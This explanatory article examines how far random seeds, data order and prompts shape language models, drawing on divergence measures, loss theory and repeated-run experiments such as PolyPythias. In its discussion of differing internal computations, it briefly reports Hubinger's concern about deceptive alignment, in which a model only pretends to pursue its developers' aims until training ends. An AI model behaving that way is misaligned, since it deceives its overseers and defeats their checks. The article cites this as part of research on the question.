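# Path dependence in language model pretraining: how far seeds, data order and prompts determine the output

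## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

In machine learning, path dependence is the degree to which a finished model depends on details of its training other than the dataset and the objective. In large language models, it can first arise during pretraining, the longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The model's parameters start as random numbers, and it is trained on the text in a random order. Developers normally pretrain each model only once, so they rarely see how it would have turned out with different starting numbers or a different order.

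In January 2023, a contributor to an AI alignment research forum argued that pretraining has relatively little path dependence, meaning that training a model again with a different seed or data order would produce much the same model. The argument is based on how models respond to prompts, the pieces of text that users give them to continue. A prompt worded like a news headline about climate change and European farming tends to produce a news story. If the prompt is reworded as the title of a meta-analysis on the same subject, the model produces something closer to a scientific paper, perhaps with different facts in it. Because the wording of the prompt changes the output so much, and because models seem to follow their dataset closely, the contributor concluded that most of the difference in output comes from the prompt.

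The contributor called all this "highly speculative", having thought about it for less than a day and never trained a language model. The only test was an informal one in which GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX, two models from different developers, were prompted with the titles of academic papers. Both usually went on to write a paper, but its format varied between attempts. The punctuation after the title seemed to narrow the possible continuations most. The test could not isolate the effect of the models' random numbers, because the models also differ in size and training data.

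The contributor also made a testable prediction that three models trained on the same dataset should give similar answers to a well-specified prompt, and that the randomness in how a model picks its words should produce far more variation than the differences between the three. The contributor allowed for exceptions, such as an obscure fact that occurs once in the data, near the start for one model and near the end for another, or an input unlike anything in the training text, like one character repeated many times.

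The argument is weak where it moves from prompts to training. Showing that prompts have a large effect on output does not measure the effect of training accidents, such as the seed and data order, which could also be large. The two could also interact, so that models from different training runs agree on most prompts but differ on a few. Settling the question requires training the model repeatedly and dividing the variation in output among its causes.

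### From a prompt to a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, called the prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Together, these probabilities are the model's conditional distribution for that prompt. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

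To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. This is called sampling, and it is why a model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model computes a score for each token, and the software divides every score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" to 0.59 and lowers "that" to 0.02, and a temperature of 0.1 raises "all" to 0.95. A temperature of 10 makes the four tokens almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

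As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always produces the same string. An experimenter can therefore eliminate sampling noise by lowering the temperature, but this doesn't remove the difference between two models' underlying probabilities. The forum prediction that noise outweighs the differences between models can thus hold at commonly used temperatures and fail near zero.

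The prompt does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns text into probabilities. Training sets the weights. At each position in the training text, the training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model above incurs a loss of about 0.82 if that token is "all" and about 2.53 if it is "that". The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss and moves on to the next batch.

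During pretraining the model always receives the true preceding text, even where its own guess was wrong, a practice that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. A bad guess early in pretraining therefore does not affect what text the model sees later. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely, so the model helps generate its own training data. The forum contributor expected moderate to high path dependence there and gave a toy example. Suppose a model writes ten answers, and the only two correct ones happen to use British spelling. Training then rewards the spelling along with the correctness, so the next round of answers contains more British spelling, and this chance preference grows over further rounds.

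The contrast is sound, but it rules out only one way that accidents could grow. Pretraining has its own feedback, because each adjustment starts from the weights that earlier ones produced. Also, most people use a model only after developers have trained it further to follow instructions and give the answers people prefer. Two chat assistants can differ because of this later training even if their pretrained versions were similar.

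### What a random seed fixes

Computers usually produce random numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a single number, the random seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. In pretraining, the seed usually determines the initialisation, meaning the values of the weights before training, and the data order, meaning the order in which the model is trained on its text. A run is one complete training from random starting weights. The standard way to study path dependence is to repeat a run with a new seed and everything else unchanged.

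*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of this kind for models that write text from left to right. It has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all trained on the Pile, a collection of English documents of about 300 billion tokens. The runs share their code and settings. The software shuffles the documents using the run's seed, then packs them end to end into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a document has different neighbours in each run and the cuts fall in different places. No two runs therefore use the same sequences, although all the sequences are made from the same documents, which is why van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order".

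When the seed changes both the initialisation and the data order, a difference between two runs could come from either. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs at 160 million weights in which only one of the two varied, tracking which kinds of text contributed most and least to learning as training went on. The overall pattern was the same in both sets of runs. Data order seemed to introduce somewhat more variation than initialisation, but the evidence for this is thin because the larger deviation appeared mainly in one seed.

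Such comparisons are rare because training is expensive. The experiments at 3 billion weights in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens, and most configurations were run only once. For the most important one, the researchers trained two more seeds, changing both initialisation and data order. The three ordinary runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks, a spread of half a point. The spread was 1.6 points on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. Three runs are too few to estimate a spread well, but these figures illustrate a common difficulty, which is that an average can vary little between runs while some of the scores in it vary more.

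### Measuring how far apart two runs are

Test scores compare runs only through right and wrong answers. A finer comparison uses the probabilities themselves, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, apply it to the next-token predictions of pairs of runs. For a given prompt, take each possible next token, divide its probability under run A by its probability under run B, and take the logarithm. Then average these logarithms, weighting each token by its probability under run A:

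KL(A‖B) = Σ p_A(token) × ln( p_A(token) / p_B(token) )

Suppose that only two tokens can follow "The professor said that". Run A gives "he" a probability of 0.8 and "she" 0.2, while run B gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. If run B had given 0.78 and 0.22, the divergence would be about 0.001, and if the two runs agreed exactly it would be zero. The divergence has no upper limit. If one run gave 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gave the reverse, it would be about 4.5. The order of the runs also matters, since swapping them in the first example gives about 0.10 instead of 0.09.

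This number is the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one token drawn from run A provides for its having come from A and not from B. At 0.09, one token is very weak evidence, because either run could easily have produced it. Over fifty independent draws, the evidence adds up to about 4.6 on average, which corresponds to odds of nearly 100 to 1. Sampling noise can therefore hide the difference between two runs in any one answer even when the difference is easy to detect across many answers. Even if the forum prediction is correct, the runs would not be interchangeable.

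Fehlauer and colleagues average the divergence over many contexts and pairs of seeds. They prefer divergence to the correlation between two runs' predictions, which earlier work had used, because correlation can miss real differences. For example, the predictions of two models that use only word frequencies and differ only in temperature would correlate almost perfectly, even though the models assign different probabilities. However, the average divergence can be low even when runs disagree sharply in a few contexts.

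### Path dependence and its parts

The term entered discussions of AI alignment through a concern about which model training produces when several would fit the training data equally well. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described two extremes. Under high path dependence, separate training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each model happens to learn along the way. Under low path dependence, similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens early on.

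Hubinger cited evidence for both high and low path dependence. The evidence for high path dependence came from repeated fine-tuning (short further training) of BERT, an earlier language model, on identical data. Some of the resulting models handled new test material alike and others very differently. The evidence for low path dependence was grokking, in which a small network trained on arithmetic appears for a long time to learn nothing useful and then settles on an exact method. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, and added that the two extremes do not cover every case. Neither piece of evidence is about pretraining a language model on general text. The BERT runs varied fine-tuning, which comes after pretraining, and arithmetic has exact solutions, which most writing lacks.

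Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar then defined path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and to its dynamics, meaning the order and manner in which the model learns things. The term does not cover changes of dataset. A model trained on French novels and one trained on computer code differ because they have learned different distributions, and they would still differ if accidents of training had no effect. The forum contributor also excluded changes of dataset, but expected the dataset's contents and size to matter a good deal. Researchers disagree about whether a deliberate change early in training should count as path dependence.

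Hebbar and Hubinger divided path dependence into eight properties. They suspected, but did not prove, that the eight occur together. Four of them correspond to experiments on language models.

The most direct measure of path dependence is variance across runs. Researchers train several times with different seeds and compare how the final models behave on new inputs and how their internal representations differ. The runs may vary along a continuum or fall into distinct clusters. Given five closely related reasoning questions, for instance, each run might answer yes to all five or no to all five. A distribution with two clusters like this is called bimodal. An average over such runs describes none of them, and a researcher with only one run cannot tell that a second cluster exists.

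Sensitivity to early interventions is how much the final model depends on deliberate changes made early in training. Developers might add some special training examples or a small amount of human feedback early on, then leave the rest of training unchanged. If the effect is still there at the end, early training has a lasting influence on the result. Survival of circuits is one way that could happen. A circuit is a group of components inside a model that together carry out a computation, such as capitalizing the first letter of a sentence. Some circuits may form early and persist, while others may be replaced later in training by more efficient ones, which would remove whatever an early accident or intervention had added to the old circuits.

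Developers would like to examine a model halfway through training, while it is simpler, and rely on the findings later. High path dependence makes this more reasonable, because properties that appear early tend to stay. But it also makes a safety result from one laboratory less likely to carry over to another, because small details of training can make models with similar recipes behave differently. The laboratories may then have to match each other's procedures very exactly. When path dependence is low, similar recipes give similar models, but a reassuring check at the halfway point may be of little use, since later training can reorganise what the check examined.

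### Three questions inside the claim

"Initial training has little path dependence" combines three statements, and evidence for one of them can leave the others open.

One question is whether runs agree on ordinary text, meaning text like the training data, where the loss applies directly to every prediction. The forum claim is most plausible here, because training pushes all the runs to fit the same documents, and a run that differed greatly from the others on common phrases would generally have a higher loss. Average loss, KL divergence on held-out text and scores on familiar tasks all help answer this question.

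Training puts much less pressure on how a model handles unusual inputs than on how it handles common ones, so separate runs may disagree on them. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives an example from image classification, in which a network learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. Colour and shape are equally good guides throughout training, so only a test with the colours swapped shows which one the network relies on. According to Hubinger, it is always colour, so the runs agree even though the training data fit either rule. For other ambiguities, the result may depend on the seed, and only repeated training can show whether it does.

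Two training runs can produce networks that give the same outputs by different computations, just as two programs can sort a list by different methods. The forum contributor expected quite similar circuits for many tasks, perhaps in different layers, but allowed that the circuits might fall into several clusters. Networks that agree on ordinary text may still compute their outputs quite differently, although networks that carried out exactly the same computation would agree on every input. Hubinger is concerned with an extreme case of this, in which a model that pursues its developers' aims and one that only pretends to until training ends would behave identically during training.

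## Why one dataset should lead to one distribution, and where that argument stops

The training loss gives a stronger reason to expect similar models from repeated runs than the forum contributor's impression that models follow their dataset closely. Every run reduces the same loss on the same text, and for any context in that text, only one set of predictions minimizes the expected loss. Runs that train well should therefore end up near those predictions, whatever their initial weights.

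### One best prediction for each context

Take a single context, meaning the text before some token, and let p be the true distribution of the next token in the kind of writing that the dataset samples. If a model predicts the distribution q, its expected loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = −Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. It depends only on the text, so no model can reduce it. The KL divergence from the data to the model is the excess loss, which is zero only when q equals p. A perfect learner therefore has exactly one best conditional distribution for every context that occurs. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) calls a model that learns these distributions an ideal estimator and describes pretraining as an attempt to approximate it.

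Real runs fall short of the ideal, and they can do so in different directions. Suppose writers continue "The committee met on" with "Monday" half the time and "Tuesday" half the time. The entropy is then 0.693 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). Run A gives "Monday" a probability of 0.6 and "Tuesday" 0.4, so its expected loss is 0.714 nats, an excess of about 0.02. Run B gives them 0.4 and 0.6 and has the same loss. Runs with equal losses can therefore make different predictions, but small excess losses limit how much those predictions can differ.

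The limit comes from Pinsker's inequality, which says that the total variation distance between distributions p and q is at most √(KL(p‖q)/2). Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. An excess loss of 0.02 nats therefore puts a run within 0.1 of the data, and by the triangle inequality, two such runs are at most 0.2 apart. Runs A and B are 0.2 apart, so they differ almost as much as the bound allows. The same calculation works for averages over many contexts, because the average of the square roots of several numbers never exceeds the square root of the numbers' average.

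The bound weakens quickly as the excess loss grows. If each run has an excess of 0.5 nats, each may be as far as 0.5 from the data distribution, so the bound on the distance between the runs is 1, which holds for any two distributions. Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary writing exactly, so researchers can only estimate how much of a real model's loss is excess.

Length has a similar effect, because excess loss adds up from token to token. At 0.02 nats per token, a 25-token passage has an excess loss of 0.5 nats, and the bound on the distance between the two runs' distributions over whole passages is again 1. However, two runs could be much closer than these bounds allow. Runs with the same architecture and data may make the same errors, in which case they would be almost identical to each other even though both differ from the data.

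### Contexts that the loss barely constrains

Rare contexts add very little to the average loss. Suppose one context accounts for a millionth of the positions in the training text. Run A predicts the right token there with near certainty, while run B gives it a probability of 0.7%, so B's loss there is about 5 nats higher. This raises B's average loss by only 0.000005 nats. If B did this badly on 4,000 equally rare contexts, its average loss would rise by 0.02 nats.

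So training puts very little pressure on the model to get any one rare context right. But a context with a frequency of one in a million still occurs about 300,000 times in the Pile, and each occurrence moves the weights towards the right answer, so a large model could well learn it. The model is less likely to learn a fact that appears only three times in the whole dataset. A low average loss doesn't guarantee that it has learned either one.

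Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proved a version of this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They started with a distribution that has this ability and built another that lacks it, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence between the two. Their construction swaps the probabilities of the two likeliest answers after certain long prompts and leaves almost everything else alone. Longer prompts are less probable, so making the swap after longer prompts adds less to the divergence. The proof shows that such a distribution exists, but not whether ordinary training would produce it.

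Two trained models with nearly the same loss can differ considerably in how well they learn in context from prompts unlike their training text. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) trained several small networks on artificial text and tested them on prompts made of examples. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers both reached a loss of 1.33 on held-out text and answered 81% and 85% of the prompts correctly, a gap within the margin of error. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly. Because these networks differ in design, the comparison does not measure the effect of a seed.

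When a prompt has no chance of occurring in the training text, the loss does not constrain the answer. Reizinger and colleagues trained a Transformer on strings such as "aabb", in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. No such string begins "abaa", so a perfectly trained model could continue that prompt with two b's, which would keep the numbers equal, or with something else. Over 20 seeds, the trained models kept the numbers equal on 43.7% of such prompts on average. The researchers then trained two more models with an additional loss term, one with examples that encouraged the rule and one with examples that undermined it. Both reached the same test loss as the ordinary model, but their scores on these prompts were very different. Because the extra examples were designed to cause those differences, the experiment shows how much the loss allows models to differ,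 but it doesn't measure how much they differ when only the seed changes.

Most prompts that people write are new. *Simulators*, the essay by the pseudonymous writer janus that shaped the forum contributor's view, notes that the vast majority of prompts that produce coherent text never occur as openings in the training data. An argument that covered only contexts in the dataset would therefore miss most of what a model does. A model's behaviour in new contexts depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Repeated runs share an architecture and a method, so they may well extend to new prompts in the same way, but this is a separate assumption that does not follow from the loss decomposition. *Simulators* concedes that many rules might predict the training text equally well and diverge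 outside it. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, warns that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, it "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution".

The loss also determines a network's predictions without determining its weights. Reordering the units inside a network, for example, changes its weights but not its outputs. Two networks with different weights but the same outputs can respond differently to further training. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment that compared a small Transformer embedded in a larger one with the solution reached by training the larger one in the ordinary way. Both had the same pretraining loss, but their accuracy after fine-tuning differed by 10%.

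Runs with similar predictions don't necessarily have similar internal representations, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input before choosing a token. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed that if two models give exactly the same probabilities everywhere, and their representations are varied enough, their final representations are the same up to a linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. A small KL divergence between the models doesn't guarantee this. The researchers constructed pairs of models whose divergence shrinks towards zero while their representations stay fixed and no linear transformation relates them. They also found markedly different representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well.

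### Prompting as evidence about the source

The forum contributor's confidence in prompts depends on the idea that a prompt gives the model evidence about where the text came from. Text on the internet comes from many sources, such as newspapers, journals and message boards, and the next token depends on the source, so a good predictor has to infer the source from the words so far. In *Simulators*, the ideal result of pretraining is a system that does this by Bayes' rule, and a user writes a prompt to set the conditions for its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues extend the idea from authors to the wider world. On their account, a model infers which hidden circumstances most probably led to the text in the prompt, and predicts what else those circumstances would produce.

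A small invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 80% of texts about European farming are news stories and 20% are scientific papers. A certain title, worded like a meta-analysis, heads 1 in 1,000 of the news stories and 36 in 1,000 of the papers. Bayes' rule multiplies each source's share by the probability of the title:

- News: 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008
- Papers: 0.2 × 0.036 = 0.0072

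Given the title, the probability that the text is a paper is 0.0072/0.0080, or 90%, and the probability that it is a news story is 10%. Suppose that "Abstract" is the next word in half of the papers and 1% of the news stories. The model averages over the sources, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 45%. Without the title, the average would be about 11%. If the software then samples "Abstract", that word is further evidence, and the probability of a paper rises to 99.8%. One early draw can therefore determine the format of everything after it, which may be why GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX continued the same title in different formats on different attempts.

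In this picture, runs can differ even when they have learned the same things about what papers and news stories look like. Suppose another run underestimates how often papers use this wording, and puts it at 4 in 1,000. It then gives the two sources equal probability, and its probability for "Abstract" is about 26% instead of 45%. The same ninefold error would hardly matter on a clearer prompt. If the wording were really 10,000 times as common in papers as in news, the error would lower the probability of a paper only from 99.96% to 99.6%. The picture therefore supports the forum prediction for well-specified prompts, and suggests that runs will differ most on prompts whose source is uncertain.

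Xie and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem. In their setting, each training document has a hidden "concept", which determines how its tokens follow one another, and the prompt is a list of examples that share one concept. The ideal predictor averages over all the concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Each example favours the true concept over its rivals, so a rival's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Real documents do not string unrelated examples together, so the prompt as a whole is improbable, and the joins between examples add misleading evidence. The theorem requires each example to carry more evidence about the concept than the joins obscure. Under that condition and some further assumptions, the true concept outweighs its rivals and the predictor gives the best possible answer.

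The experiments confirmed this on a small scale, with about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Models did not learn from the examples when they were trained on a single concept or prompted with concepts absent from training, so a model can select among sources only if its training data included them.

The theorem is seriously limited as evidence about path dependence, though, because it assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly, which already rules out differences between runs. Reizinger and colleagues use the same setting to construct an example showing that the conclusion can fail when the fit is only nearly exact.

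Later work has also questioned how far real models follow Bayes' rule. A Bayesian predictor's forecasts have the martingale property, which means that its current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it would make after seeing more data. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss of a coin. If it then generates ten more tosses, and this is repeated many times, its forecasts after those tosses should still average 0.6. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that researchers in 2024 found violations of this property on several artificial tasks and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds that Xie and colleagues' theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

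*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) provides more favourable evidence. Given prompts listing the results of biased coin tosses, models made predictions that broadly followed Bayes' rule as the tosses accumulated. The errors came mainly from poor initial estimates of the coin's bias and much less from poor updating. If that holds more widely, differences between training runs should be largest for short prompts, where initial estimates matter most, though the study did not compare seeds.

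Wagner and Abend object to treating all of a model's probabilities as the same kind. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates writing may give "heads" more than 60%, because people write about heads more often. A model that reports the chance of the event should state 60%. A model that guesses the result should always guess heads, since that is right most often. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate writing, so the argument from the loss applies to the probabilities it gives to text. The argument gives no direct reason to expect two runs to agree when they state a probability or choose an answer, and agreement between runs is not evidence that either is correct about the coin.

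### From sensitive prompts to similar runs

The forum argument's premise that prompts have a large effect is well supported. Xie and colleagues put the same four examples into all 24 possible orders and found that accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders. But a large prompt effect does not imply that runs differ little, as a hypothetical example shows. Two runs each receive two prompts about climate change and farming, and an experimenter records how often the continuation includes a numerical estimate of crop losses.

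| | News headline | Meta-analysis title |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Run 2 | 50% | 90% |

Changing the prompt adds 40 percentage points in both runs, and changing the run adds the same amount for both prompts. Someone with access only to run 1 sees just the top row and correctly concludes that the prompt matters a great deal. But they can't tell whether the seed matters, because the top row would be the same if the seed had no effect and run 2 had also given 10% and 50%. They couldn't distinguish the two cases by trying more prompts on run 1.

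Averages can also hide differences between runs. If run 2 had given 50% for the headline and 10% for the title, both runs would average 30% but differ by 40 points on each prompt. We would expect this seed-by-prompt interaction if runs weight the evidence in ambiguous prompts differently. Great sensitivity to wording might also make runs less alike, because if a comma can change a model's estimate of the source, so can a slight difference in how two runs treat commas.

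The shares of the variation must add up to 100%, so a large share for the prompt does leave little for the seed. But the total includes the variation between runs, so nobody can calculate the shares from one run. The forum contributor's other premise, that models follow their dataset closely, is much better support for low path dependence. It amounts to the claim that excess loss is small, so it has the gaps already described for rare and new prompts.

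### Training as a random draw

If many solutions fit the data equally well, the result depends on which one training reaches, and training may reach each with roughly the probability that Bayesian sampling would give it. One way to picture Bayesian sampling is to repeatedly draw a network's weights at random and keep only the networks that fit the training data. Those networks are samples from the Bayesian posterior. Some functions correspond to far more settings of the weights than others, so they turn up far more often.

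*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared this posterior with the results of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each time, they stopped when it classified all 10,000 training images correctly and recorded its labels for 100 new images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label those images, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the results, and the same labellings dominated the posterior. For each of these, the SGD and posterior probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The researchers found similar agreement for other training methods and looser agreement for a network that classified film reviews.

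If pretraining worked like this, the path would not matter on average, because the dataset and architecture would fix the probability of each possible model regardless of details such as the data order. Two runs could still produce different models, since each run would be a single draw. If 20 labellings were equally likely, two runs would produce the same one only 5% of the time. The differences could be minor, though. The networks in the main experiment mislabelled fewer than two of the 100 images on average, so two of them would typically disagree on fewer than four.

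These classifiers differ greatly from a language model. They fitted their training data perfectly, whereas a language model cannot predict every token of its training text. Mingard and colleagues also had to estimate the posterior with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

Later work has given mixed results. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew weights at random until a network fitted its training examples. Widening the network made SGD-trained networks more accurate on new examples but left the accuracy of the randomly drawn ones mostly unchanged, so SGD must contribute a bias of its own. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, and proved that most solutions that fit the data generalise well when the network is deep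 relative to its width, but not when it is wide relative to its depth.

The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used 30, 300 and 600 images and found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew. This trend gives some support to the view that training on very large datasets leaves little path dependence. But Pakman and colleagues compared accuracy, and two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes.

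Even researchers sympathetic to the idea doubt its strict form. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) trained many networks on a toy dataset and found that SGD favoured one cluster of solutions more than the posterior did, though the two nearly matched after a mathematical adjustment to the SGD probabilities. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the posterior, and proposes the weaker claim that training selects among low-loss weights reasonably fairly. Under that claim, how much two language models would differ depends on how many distinct models share most of the probability, and the experiments on small classifiers cannot determine that number.

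## How far apart the predictions of repeated runs are

Experiments on small classifiers don't show how much two language models would differ after training on the same text, so better evidence comes from repeating pretraining itself. Much of that evidence comes from the PolyPythias, which van der Wal and colleagues released. They consist of ten runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Five of the fifty runs come from the earlier Pythia models, and the researchers trained the other 45. Each run takes 143,000 steps of about two million tokens. The researchers saved 154 copies of the model, called checkpoints, during each run, so others can compare the runs throughout training as well as at the end.

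### Agreement on multiple-choice answers

Van der Wal and colleagues gave every run a set of multiple-choice tests, including two of school-level science, ARC Easy and SciQ. The testing software takes the option that the model considers most probable as its answer, so sampling noise plays no part. To compare the answers of two runs, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

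κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two runs always choose the same answer, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than chance. If both runs choose each of four options equally often, they would match on 25% of questions by chance. A kappa of 0.5 then means they match on 62.5% of questions, and a kappa of 0.7 means they match on 77.5%.

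The researchers compared each run with the seed 0 run of the same size. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. Two finished runs would therefore give different answers to more than a third of four-option questions, even though their accuracy was generally similar. The agreement between a run's final answers and its own answers at step 10,000, when it had processed only 7% of its text, was also about 0.5.

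Around step 1,000, the models were only starting to give non-random answers, and the researchers suspect that all the runs were making the same wrong choices. The early peak therefore does not show that the runs had learned the same science.

Much of the disagreement at the end could come from questions the models were too weak to answer. Suppose two runs have learned the same half of the answers and choose independently at random on the rest. On four-option questions, each would score 62.5% and their kappa would be 0.5, even though the seed had no effect on what either had learned. Real models don't choose purely at random. A model that hasn't learned the answer may still favor options with common words, and runs trained on the same text may share that bias, which raises agreement. But when two options are almost equally probable, a tiny difference between runs is enough to change the answer,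 which lowers agreement.

On four of the harder tests, including ARC Challenge and WinoGrande, models of every size scored no better than random choice, so disagreement on these tests is little evidence of whether runs acquire different skills. Poor tests can also exaggerate differences between runs. Gender bias scores varied widely between seeds, but the researchers attribute this to unreliable benchmarks and not to real differences in bias. Kappa alone is not enough to distinguish random guessing or unreliable benchmarks from a real effect of the seed.

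Two of the fifty runs did turn out very differently. Seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters were the only runs with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both also had loss spikes, sudden jumps in the training loss. Statistics of the weights, such as their variance, showed that these two runs had departed from the usual course of training long before their test scores fell. However, the researchers could reliably predict a run's final score only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

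These failures count as path dependence, since the dataset and objective were the same as in the healthy runs. But developers can see a loss spike as it happens, and would probably return to an earlier checkpoint or start again. Runs that behave differently despite equally good losses would be a more serious problem for the forum claim.

### Runs that grow apart while they improve

Comparing the probabilities avoids the problem of near ties. Fehlauer and colleagues did this for five of the ten PolyPythias runs at each size, using 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the Pile. They define convergence as the negative of the expected KL divergence between runs, so it is zero when the runs' predictions are identical and becomes more negative as they differ more.

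As training progressed, convergence went through four phases:

| Steps | Similarity between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Very little; all tokens are still about equally probable |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | How to use the context |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly | How to make better use of longer contexts |

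The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs' predictions got closer to the data but further from each other. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the next word after "She poured the" is "tea" half the time and "milk" the other half. The table gives each run's probabilities for "tea", "milk" and all other words, with the excess loss and the divergence in nats.

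| Stage | Run A | Run B | Excess loss of each run | Divergence between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency only | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Some use of context | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Further training | 0.52, 0.46, 0.02 | 0.46, 0.52, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Both runs improve at every stage. At first they make the same large error, because word frequencies are easy to learn and are the same for both. They then learn to use the context in different ways, so their errors are smaller but no longer the same. By the last stage, the errors are so small that their predictions cannot be far apart.

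The predictions of repeated runs converged again faster in larger models. Runs of the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they were at the start, when their weights were random, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn a stable distribution. The trend with size may be stronger than their results show, because the five runs at 410 million parameters include seed 3, one of the two failures. Seed 3 is in four of the ten possible pairs, so the runs of that size that did not fail are probably closer together. The timing of the early phases is less certain, because the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was still rising then.

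Agreement also varied widely between tokens, which the average does not show. Runs agreed much better on common tokens than on rare ones, and better on function words such as "the" and "of" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, finished runs agreed less than untrained models, which all give nearly equal probabilities to every token. In examples from ordinary prose, the divergence ranged from about 0.01 to 2.87, with a middle group at about 0.41.

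This broadly fits the expectation that the loss allows runs to differ most where the training data provide the least evidence. The match is indirect, though, because that expectation is about rare contexts, while these results are grouped by how common the predicted token is, and a common token can follow a rare context.

### The size of the gap

We can judge whether the difference between seeds is large by comparing it with other differences. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) measured several in the same unit, bits per byte, in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. A bit is about 0.69 nats, and a byte is roughly one letter of English text.

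| Models compared | KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| One run at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 (median) |
| Different seeds at 410 million parameters | about 0.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |
| Two models of the same type, such as Llama 2 | 0.95 (median) |
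| Two models chosen at random from all types | 2.2 (median) |

On this scale, changing the seed has a small effect. The divergence between the 410-million-parameter model and the next size up, the 1-billion-parameter model, is 0.28, more than twice the divergence between seeds. The figures for fine-tuning and rounding come from other models, so they are only a rough guide to what those changes would do to a Pythia model.

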